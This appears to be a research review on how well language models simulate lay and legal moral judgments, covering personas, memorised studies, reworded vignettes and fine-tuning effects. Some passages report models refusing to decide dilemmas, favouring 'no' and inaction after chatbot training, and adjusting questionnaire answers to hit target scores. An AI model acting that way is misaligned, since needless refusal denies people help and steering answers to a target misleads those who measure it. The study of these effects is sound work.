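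Personas moved six of the eight models closer to the lay averages, by about 0.3 points on each question. The average reduction in distance was just significant (p = .049). But each human average has a sampling error of about 0.25 points, so a new group of 57 laypeople could have changed the lay averages by as much as the personas changed the models' answers. Personas did not significantly change the models' distance from the legally trained group (p = .50). If the personas had replaced a lawyer's judgment with a layperson's, we would expect the models to move away from the lawyers as they approached the laypeople.

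#### A version with two conditions

Another experiment in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* would make a better test, because it measures how responses differ between two versions of a story. The researchers asked 100 laypeople what they would do if a car dealer had lied to them about fees. In one version the contract disclosed the fees in fine print that the buyer had not read, and in the other it did not mention them. With the fine print, 73% said they would put up with the charge and 10% mentioned legal action. Without it, those figures were 15% and 57%.

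Lawyers should react less than laypeople to the fine print, since courts often allow a claim for fraud even when the written contract contradicts what the seller said. They should still react somewhat, because the buyer's case is even simpler without the fine print. A researcher could give a model the versions with and without the fine print and have it answer as a layperson, as a lawyer and with no assigned role. If the model has learned how the two groups differ, the fine print should discourage the simulated layperson much more than the simulated lawyer. Only laypeople took part in the original experiment, so the researcher would first have to run it with lawyers.

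Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that telling laypeople about the laws against deceiving consumers changed their view of fine-print fraud but did not completely remove the effect of the fine print. A model that plays a layperson well should likewise move only part of the way toward the lawyer's answer when the prompt explains the law. If it simply gave the lawyer's answer, it would probably be applying the rule in the prompt instead of answering as a layperson would.

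### Where models depart from people

In other experiments, the models' answers differed from people's in ways that help to show what the default voice is like.

#### Reasonable amounts

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for numbers instead of ratings. Their 25 questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The models came from six companies, and the newest was from 2025. Each model answered every question 20 times without a persona. The researchers put the same questions to 500 people, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. They told both the people and the models to imagine they were judging in a legal setting for a legal purpose.

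Patel and colleagues conclude that the models approximated people's answers fairly well. On most questions the typical answers were similar in size, but statistical tests found that the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions. The amount of variation also differed on 20, usually because the models agreed with one another more than people did. Only the questions about construction delays and a co-worker's inappropriate comments showed no significant difference on any of the three tests.

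| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues describe these differences as a possible leaning towards government and corporations. Some of the differences could instead come from models repeating legal figures. The American immigration statute sets a 90-day period for removing someone who has been ordered to leave, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for a landlord's notice, which Californian law presumes is reasonable. The researchers think it unlikely that a model could find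 the answers to their questions in its training data, but a well-known legal figure was available for these two questions.

Reciting the law cannot fully explain the models' answers, because those on detention were spread widely around 90 days and there is no rule about how much of its profits a car maker should spend on safety. To test for recitation, a researcher could ask separately what the law allows and what an ordinary person would think reasonable. If the answer for the ordinary person fell from 90 days towards 10, that would mean the model could already give the lay judgment but gave the legal figure because the instructions mentioned a legal setting.

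The same study compared the models' overall pattern of answers with those of different groups of people. The models' answers were closer to those of people with a bachelor's degree than to those of people with less education, and closer to those of people over 45 than to those of younger people. They were also closer to the answers of white people and of men. All the differences were small, from 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations. Their high statistical significance has limited meaning, because the researchers compared thousands of simulated pairs of respondents, and drawing more pairs makes even a tiny difference significant. The tilt towards education fits with the idea that models answer by default in a somewhat more professional voice than the public's, but it is weak evidence that they do.

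#### Moral dilemmas under instruction

A model's answers can differ from laypeople's without being closer to lawyers'. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 stories about runaway trolleys and similar dilemmas, in most of which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies. They repeated each request 25 times with o3-mini, 25 to 100 times with GPT-4, and 100 times with GPT-3.5.

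The models were considerably more utilitarian than people, meaning they more readily chose whatever saved the most lives. The opposing view, deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even if they save more lives. Legal systems disagree about such cases, so the models' more utilitarian answers do not make them sound like lawyers. A prompt that asks for a lawyer's answer should therefore say which country's law applies. Engel and colleagues point out that the German Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the government to shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. In 1884 an English court held that two shipwrecked sailors were not justified in killing a cabin boy to save themselves. A model that always chose to save the most lives would have reached the opposite result in both cases.

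Engel and colleagues then told the models which principle to follow. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer than GPT-4, but it often refused to decide when the two principles conflicted. The instruction to decide on deontological grounds had little effect on GPT-4's answers. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction, but did not balance the two principles when asked to.

These results limit what varying the role can show. If a model's answers change with the role, it has learned more than one pattern, but unchanged answers could mean either that it has learned only one or that it did not follow the instruction. GPT-4, for example, could explain deontological ethics well enough but did not apply it when told to. A model may also follow an instruction to play a person but not one to apply a principle, or the reverse. All three models are now old, so their individual failures matter less than the general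 point that a model may not follow such instructions.

#### Judges and textbook judging

Lawyers do not always follow doctrine. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that 31 American federal judges had already taken. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case and used a 2 by 2 design, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

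The experiment had only 31 judges, split into groups of about 15 and 16 for each comparison, so it may have missed some influence of precedent on their decisions. Still, GPT-4o behaved like a textbook judge. A model that gives the doctrinal answer when playing a lawyer may have learned what lawyers are supposed to think rather than what they do think, so researchers need to compare its answers with those of practising lawyers as well as with the legal texts.

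### What answers in a role can show

A model that gives a lay answer while playing a layperson shows that it can predict lay opinion, but it may not judge that way by default. Arbel sometimes claims more, as when he writes that for contracts like William's, models do not "by default" talk like law school graduates. The count of five models out of eight came from models playing personas, and personas had moved most of the models closer to laypeople, so the count cannot support a claim about the default. The negligence experiment offers better evidence, because even without personas the models on average gave common practice somewhat more weight than cost. A model that applied only the textbook rule would not have done that. The models' default answers therefore reflected some lay judgment, though less than the persona results alone would suggest.

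A model playing a layperson can also produce a caricature. Arbel describes research by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, who compared models playing members of a demographic group with real members and with outsiders imagining what members would say. In some cases the models sounded more like the outsiders. A model playing Mary Alvarez might likewise give a graduate's idea of how a woman with a high-school education thinks. If graduates have a fairly accurate idea, average ratings could still look right. The problem would be easier to see in individual characters' answers, which researchers could compare with those of real people of the same age, education and politics.

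The hidden-fee ratings can test whether a model distinguishes lawyers from laypeople. The two human groups differed clearly on enforcement and consent, but not on fairness. The researchers suggest that legal experience changes people's legal intuitions without much affecting their moral ones. A model that had learned this should lower its enforcement and consent ratings when it switches from answering as a layperson to answering as a lawyer, and leave its fairness ratings almost unchanged. If it lowered all three equally, it would have learned that lawyers judge the car dealer more harshly, but not which of their judgments differ from laypeople's.

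## Ruling out memory of the published studies

Even when a prompt assigns it a role, a model keeps what it learned in training, which may include the experiment itself. Researchers call this contamination. According to *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), neither the procedure nor the training data of a simulated experiment should ideally contain earlier data from that experiment, because the model could repeat them. This is hard to guarantee when someone else trained the model on an enormous body of text.

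### How a published result can produce a pass

A model could have stored the exact words of a story, the percentages in the results, or only the gist of the finding. The gist is probably the easiest to pick up, because commentators restate it in many ways. A model could easily have learned all three for the chairman story, which is one of the most reprinted in experimental philosophy. Fewer people have reprinted the consent and negligence stories, but Arbel took all three of his experiments from published studies, so memory could have influenced the model's answers in any of them.

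Comparing conditions does not remove the problem. Suppose that a model's rate of "intentional" answers to each version is the sum of J, the rate it would give if it had never met the study, and R, whatever recall adds or takes away. The difference between the versions is then

(J_harm + R_harm) − (J_help + R_help) = (J_harm − J_help) + (R_harm − R_help).

Subtracting a model's ratings of one version from its ratings of the other removes a general habit of giving high ratings, but it doesn't remove the effect of recall, because the published finding is itself a difference between the versions. A model that would itself judge both stories the same way, but repeated Knobe's percentages from memory, would show his 59-point gap.

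Models could be relying on memory of the published studies even though several of them gave the same answer to each chairman story in every session. A model that had memorized the percentages might say "intentional" in about 82% of sessions on the harm version, but one that had memorized only which answer most people gave could give that answer every time.

However, a model does not always use what was in its training data. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 said the outcome deserved "a lot of praise" in every run of the harm version and in 516 of 520 runs of the help version. Its answers to the harm version changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so it was probably responding to the layout of the question more than to anything it remembered about Knobe. Researchers therefore have to test whether each model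 remembers the published studies instead of assuming that it does.

### Asking the model what it remembers

The easiest check is to show a model the first half of a vignette and ask it to continue, or to ask which study the story comes from. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports similar checks on 21 models, using four common psychological questionnaires. The models accurately recalled the questions and understood how to score them. They could also adjust their answers to reach a target score, which shows that knowledge of a test can affect how a model answers it.

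Another check is to ask the model for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked it for the effect size. The researchers flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. This rule would work badly for the chairman story. Knobe's original effect and the one in the *Many Labs 2* replication differ by 0.30 standard deviations, so a test based on the original would miss a model that recalled the replication. It would also miss a model that remembered only the direction of the effect, which would be enough to match the direction of the human result.

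Recognition tests can also give false alarms. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which models were given four versions of a description of a place and had to pick the one that appeared word for word in a public dataset. GPT-6 Luna gave the published version the highest probability on 47.2% of 200 items, well above the 25% expected by chance. It also gave the unaltered text the highest probability on 47.2% of items in a matching quiz made from unpublished descriptions, so its score seems to reflect the style of unaltered text rather than memory. A second model, Jev-1.14, scored 38.5% on the published items and 31.0% on the unpublished ones, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 items in each quiz.

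A test of recall for the chairman story should also include new stories in the same style. If a model correctly completes only Knobe's story, it has memorized the text, though it may not use that memory when it judges the story. Failure to complete Knobe's story is weaker evidence, because the model may have retained the gist without the exact words, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce published text.

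### Changing the names and the setting

Moving a story to a new setting makes its exact wording less useful to a model that has memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) changed the surface form of benchmark questions that have correct answers. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics, but by only 2.1 in history. The researchers had separately searched the web for the questions and flagged 66.7% of the philosophy items and 22.2% of those on moral disputes as contaminated. They take the agreement between the two methods as evidence of memory. This is reasonable evidence, but new wording can also make a legal or ethical question harder to understand.

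With moral dilemmas, there is also no correct answer to check against. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) turned the trolley problem into a story about an aeroplane crash, and most models' answers were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. However, the models had to judge whether an action was permissible in the classic version, while in the aeroplane version they had to make a decision. Many models' judgments and decisions were already inconsistent when both were about a trolley, so the change of setting may have had little to do with the result.

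Raimondi and colleagues come closest to such a test for side effects. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The fine-tuned models showed the effect across the whole set, so their answers didn't depend only on the text of the chairman story. But the scenarios come from earlier research on people, and Bill's indifference is described in nearly the same words as the chairman's. A model that had learned the gist of Knobe's finding could apply it to Bill. It could also be reacting to an alarming word such as "kill", which remains when the names and setting change.

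### Keeping the wording and changing the meaning

A stronger test changes the meaning of a scenario while keeping most of its words. A model that relies on memory or surface cues should give nearly the same answer to both versions, while people change theirs. Schröder and colleagues ran this test on 30 moral scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, and human ratings changed much more than the models' did.

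They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, after being given some rated examples. Both the people and the models were warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these were not errors. The table gives average ratings for four of the pairs.

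| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

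GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved for the first three changes. Its rating moved more for the rats, but it still didn't rate the traps as ethical. Over all 30 scenarios, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of the same Llama model trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments, and this extra training made little difference here.

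The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original wording, but at .46 to .64 on the new wording. A model that ignored every change and repeated people's ratings of the original scenarios would score .54, the correlation between the two sets of human ratings. GPT-4o-mini did no better than this, at .53, despite its near-perfect match on the original scenarios. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, at .64 and .61.

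Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain this. About 187 people rated each set, so most of the averages should be accurate to within about 0.3 points. A more serious limitation is that the result does not separate memory of the original scenarios from a reaction to words such as "prisoners" and "release". A researcher could tell them apart by adding a third set that keeps the original meaning but uses entirely new words. If a model still agreed with people on that set, memory of the exact text could not explain the agreement.

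#### A chairman story with the words reversed

The same approach can distinguish a lay schema from a surface cue in Knobe's experiment. The new version should break the link between the word "harm" and a bad outcome but otherwise stay as close to the original story as possible.

Suppose the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits, and it will also harm the mosquitoes that spread malaria in nearby villages. He replies that he does not care at all about harming the mosquitoes and only wants the profit. The company starts the programme, which harms the mosquitoes. The second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout. Both versions use "and it will also", so the conjunction cannot be a cue. The question is whether the chairman intentionally harmed, or helped, the mosquitoes.

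If a model merely links the word "harm" with intention, it should label the harm to the mosquitoes intentional and the help unintentional. A model with a lay schema should do the opposite, because helping the mosquitoes is now the bad side effect that the chairman ignores. A model that recognises the chairman story and repeats the published answers should give the same answers as one that relies on the word "harm".

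The model might also call every bad outcome intentional, whatever the chairman knew. A further version tests this. The programme still helps the mosquitoes, but nobody tells the chairman about them and he doesn't mention them. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Side effect | Reacts to the word "harm" | Calls any bad outcome intentional | Lay schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the environment | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
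| Helps the environment | Not intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |
| Harms the mosquitoes | Intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |
| Helps the mosquitoes | Not intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Helps the mosquitoes, but the chairman does not know | Not intentional | Intentional | Not intentional |

The accounts predict shifts in opposite directions, so the test does not depend on how strongly a model reacts. It assumes that people would give the answers in the last column. Robinson, Stey and Alfano (2015), in *Reversing the side-effect effect*, offer some reason to expect this. They argue that people respond to the violation of whichever norm stands out in a story, and that the usual pattern can reverse when a different norm stands out. The mention of malaria is meant to make protecting the villagers stand out more than protecting wildlife. But some readers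 may think that harming any animal is bad, and others may find it odd to speak of helping mosquitoes, so researchers would need to try the stories on people first.

### Writing new scenarios and asking people again

If a scenario is new, a model cannot have memorised people's answers to it. In earlier work on logic, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems because the classic ones were available online. People judge arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer also fits what they believe about the world, and the researchers found a similar tendency in language models. The models could still have learned the general finding or the usual form of such problems.

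Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied the idea to moral dilemmas. They started with a collection from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In each dilemma, a person must choose whether to break a rule such as "do not kill". They used GPT-4o to write up to three new versions of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and the third replaced strangers with someone close, such as family. After checking the results by hand, they had 302 dilemmas with 585 variations.

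They gave these to 22 models, asking about each scenario 60 times, using three phrasings of the question and both orders of the two options. Averaging over these forms makes the results less dependent on the format. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule in the new versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so they were not just repeating an answer stored with the original dilemma. The change also shows that models can respond to small additions to a story, although an explicit reason for breaking a rule is probably harder to miss than a single changed word.

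The comparison with people is less encouraging, because most models reacted most strongly to having the benefits spelled out, and people did not. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with someone close shifted answers the most, by 12.2 points. Describing the suffering shifted them by 10.5 points and spelling out the benefits by 8.3.

Models that matched people's verdicts on the original dilemmas also did not necessarily shift their judgments as people did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched people's overall verdict (break the rule, follow it, or unclear) on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, did so on 35%. But when the story was made more emotional, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's (.61) than GPT-4o-mini's did (.50). Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on half of the original dilemmas,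 but its correlation for the same change was only .20.

These correlations are too uncertain to rank the models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be about .45 or higher to be unlikely by chance. Sauter and Schirmer report 18 correlations for the best-aligned model from each provider, and only three are that high. However, all but one are positive, which suggests some real agreement.

The human shifts are uncertain too. If all 132 people judged every dilemma, about 33 read each version, and the typical sampling error in a shift would be around 12 points, as large as the average human shift. Noise that large would hide much of the agreement even if a model had learned the human pattern perfectly. In a larger survey, models could well resemble people more closely than they do here.

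#### A new consent story

A new story can also reverse the roles of details in the old one. In Sommers's experiment, Steve buys a toy and cares mainly about the reward points, and people see less consent when the salesperson lies about the toy. Suppose Steve instead pays $50 for a package of travel points that comes with a free toy. He has little interest in the points and mainly wants the toy, which he plans to give to charity. The salesperson lies about either the number of points or what the toy is.

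If a model has memorised the published result as "a lie about the toy reduces consent more", it should again give the toy lie the lower consent rating. A model that has learned the lay pattern should now give the lower rating to the lie about the points, because Steve is buying the points. Human participants would have to confirm that prediction, since some may regard the free toy as part of the purchase. Legal doctrine would probably rank the two lies as the lay pattern does, so the test helps to rule out memory of the published result but not recitation of the law.

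New stories do not remove every influence of published work, because a model can apply what it has learned about the side-effect effect to a new story, just as a person who has read about it can. Remembering the finding is then harder to distinguish from having a lay schema, since both involve a general rule. The best way to separate them is to find cases where people depart from the published summary, such as a bad side effect that they do not call intentional, and see whether the model also departs from it.

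### Predicting results that nobody has published

The strongest protection against memory is to have the model answer before the human results are public. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports the largest test so far, though it did not focus on moral or legal judgment. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 answered the questions in each condition as people with different characteristics. The researchers then compared the differences between conditions in GPT-4's answers with those in the human participants' answers.

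An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of .85 between predicted and actual effects overall, and .90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. If GPT-4 had mainly been recalling results, its predictions should have been worse for the unpublished studies. The *Nature* article also reports high correlations for studies not published or posted publicly by that date, which matters because many papers circulate online long before a journal publishes them.

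In a commentary, Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4 still predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The model was also less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, although expert forecasters did about as well on those.

This is good evidence that models can predict how people will respond without having seen the answers, but weaker evidence that they can predict counterintuitive findings. In the main collection, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human participants in the project. Many of the results must therefore have been fairly predictable, and a model could do well on those and still miss a surprising result like Knobe's.

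*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that moral topics may be harder. Its system predicted the conclusions of field experiments, including some published in 2024 that were less likely to be in the training data. Almost all of its predictions were wrong for 18% of the conclusions, and it struggled particularly with topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

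Predicting average answers is also easier than predicting what will change them. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write personality questions and predict how people would answer, before 600 participants did so. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, the predicted averages correlated with the real ones at .71 for questions based on a psychiatric manual and .85 for questions based on an astrology book. GPT-4 could not have remembered the answers, because they did not exist yet. But it could have predicted them this well just by knowing that people tend to agree with flattering descriptions of themselves. The study also did not compare two versions of a story.

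A better test for surprising moral and legal judgments would compare the model with human forecasters on new stories. Let A be the actual difference between conditions in people's answers, F the average forecast of that difference by people who know the field, and M the difference in the model's answers. If the model has learned something about lay judgment that the forecasters have missed, M − F should tend to have the same sign as A − F. Forecasting errors alone can also produce this pattern, because F appears in both differences, so the researchers should use forecasts from a separate group for each one. They should also record the model's answers before collecting the human ones, and include stories on which the forecasters expect no difference.

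## Finding where in training and in the network the pattern arises

If a model gives the human answers to stories it cannot have memorised, comparing the base model with its fine-tuned version can help narrow down when in training it learned to do so. If the base model already shows the side-effect effect, it probably learned it from ordinary writing. If the effect appears only after fine-tuning, it could come from the example answers, the people who rated the model's replies, or rules the developer wanted the model to follow.

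Arbel claims that models absorb lay schemas from the way people argue in writing. If so, the pattern must already exist, at least in outline, in the base model. A pattern learned from raters could also resemble lay judgment, since raters may judge as laypeople do. But raters are a fairly small group following a company's guidelines, so such a pattern would not show that everyday writing can teach a model how people judge. Arbel tested only finished models, so the pattern he found could have come from either source.

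### The side-effect effect before and after fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from Raimondi and colleagues, who gave the same 80 scenarios to three base models and their fine-tuned versions. Half the scenarios had a bad side effect and half a good one. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether the agent caused the effect intentionally, and answered each scenario 283 times at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15. The table gives the average ratings.

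| Respondents | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning made the gap much wider in all three models and in models of other sizes. The base versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect, while their fine-tuned versions had gaps of 1.70 and 3.08. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07.

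The base models' gaps are small. Judging by the spread that Raimondi and colleagues report, the sampling error in each of the three main base models' gaps is about 0.05 points, so the gaps for Gemma and Llama are too large to be explained by chance variation in the answers, but Mistral's could be. At least some base models seem to have learned a weak version of the effect from ordinary text.

The human figures are only a rough guide, because they come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Of the three main models, only Gemma had a wider gap than people did, although Raimondi and colleagues write that models often amplify human biases. The gaps for Llama and Mistral were about half as wide as the human gap. Fine-tuning also raised the ratings for good side effects to more than 6 in each of the three models, compared with 4.47 for people. Fine-tuning seems to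 have made the models more likely to rate any foreseen effect as intentional, especially a bad one.

Raimondi and colleagues say that fine-tuning introduces the effect, but also that it may amplify an asymmetry that was already in the base model and had little influence on its answers. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and their comparison cannot show which is correct. Because they treat fine-tuning as a single step, they also cannot tell whether the example answers or the human ratings caused the change.

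### Replacing activations layer by layer

The researchers also looked for the effect inside the networks. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)),

where h_l is the list after layer l and f_l is what that layer computes. Engineers call the running total the residual stream.

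Raimondi and colleagues first compared the average activations for bad and good side effects at the last token of the prompt. The two averages were nearly the same at every layer of the base models but differed clearly in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models. This shows where the network responds differently to the two kinds of story, but a difference in activations may not affect the answer.

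To find out whether it did, they intervened in the fine-tuned model while it was working:

1. They gave the same scenario to the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. They recorded the base model's activations after a chosen layer.
3. They put these in place of the fine-tuned model's activations at the same point.
4. They let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation and produce a rating.
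5. They did this for all 80 scenarios, calculated the gap between bad and good side effects, and started again with the next layer.

At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that replacing activations at one critical layer is enough to remove the effect, without retraining.

Replacing the residual stream at one layer replaces more than that layer's output, because the stream carries the results of every earlier layer. Replacing it after layer 11 therefore gives a hybrid in which the base model computes the first 11 layers and the fine-tuned model computes the rest. If the effect disappears in this hybrid, the changes that fine-tuning made to the later layers cannot produce it by themselves, but this does not show that a single layer is responsible. The opposite replacement,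 putting the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, would show whether the changes in the early layers are enough to produce the effect.

A gap of exactly zero is also odd, because a hybrid that had gone back to the base model's judgment should have shown about the same gap as the base model, which was 0.24 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemma. Some of the difference may be luck, because the researchers report the lowest gap from any layer. Or the hybrid may have given almost the same rating for every story, which the published results can't rule out because they include only the gaps. Asking it about a plainly deliberate harm and a plainly accidental one would test this. If it still rated them very differently, the replacement would have removed the side-effect effect and left the rest of the model's judgment of intention in place.

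The researchers also checked whether the hybrids could still do other things. Average accuracy on four standard tests fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. For Mistral, the small average change was the result of large changes in opposite directions. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, while its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%. Both changes brought it closer to the base model, which scored 42.6% and 59.5%. The replacement therefore undid much of the fine-tuning along with the side-effect effect.

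### What training a chatbot can add

Some patterns that appear with fine-tuning are not found in people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct for omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have a better result. People have this bias too. The study began with 22 dilemmas, which the researchers also gave to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule, and the other nine set the greater good against self-interest.

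In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake, but this too depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

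A further experiment with 474 people reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, so their advice changed with the wording. For example, such a model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting. Both biases appeared again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit. There the difference between "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

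To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, the version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Further training therefore does not always produce these biases, but something in the chatbot's training probably did, such as examples or ratings that rewarded caution. The comparison covers only one family of models, so the biases of GPT-4o and Claude could have a different origin.

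A researcher who saw only that a model preferred inaction, as people do, might conclude that it had a lay schema. But the model was also biased towards answering "no", which people were not, and this suggests that at least some of its answers had a cruder source. The side-effect effect could mislead researchers in the same way. A general bias towards "no" would mostly cancel out in the chairman experiment, because it would affect the harm and help cases alike. But a chatbot trained to disapprove of harm might well call harmful side effects intentional for that reason alone.

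Newer models do not all lean towards "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models. A "no" can express a verdict, but it can also reflect a preference for the word itself or for its place in the list of options. To separate word from place, Huang asked whether the model approved of an action or opposed it, and printed "yes" first in half of the questions and "no" first in the rest. If d1 is the pull towards "yes" when it comes first and d2 the pull when it comes second, then

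pull of the word = (d1 + d2) / 2,

pull of the place = (d1 − d2) / 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly favoured the word "no" (−0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1) and somewhat favoured whichever option came last (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no preference for either word. But when Huang replaced the words with the labels A and B and balanced their order, Luna leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed (0.42). Huang tested only finished models, so these results do not show when in training the biases arose.

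### Separating the base model from the instructions

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version shows when a pattern becomes visible but not what shaped it, because fine-tuning may bring out something the model had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this problem by swapping the training data of two models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate.

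The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with model answers, Flan and Tulu-2. They trained each base model on each collection three times, producing 12 fine-tuned models. Each repeat used a different random starting point, to measure how much the biases vary by chance. They scored each model from −1 to 1 on every bias, based on how much its answers changed when the question included something that biases people.

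If the instructions determine a model's biases, the two models trained on Flan should have similar scores, even though they started from different base models. If the base model determines them, the two models built on OLMo should resemble each other, even though they learned from different instructions. One of the measures that Itzhak and colleagues used to compare these groupings was the silhouette score. For each model it is

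s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance between its biases and those of the models in its own group, and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups barely differ.

Grouping the models by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Grouping by base model also did better on four other measures. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

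The base model clearly mattered more than the instructions in this experiment, but the score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. Chance differences between training runs also mattered. The new models' bias scores, averaged over three runs, correlated at only .49 and .59 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

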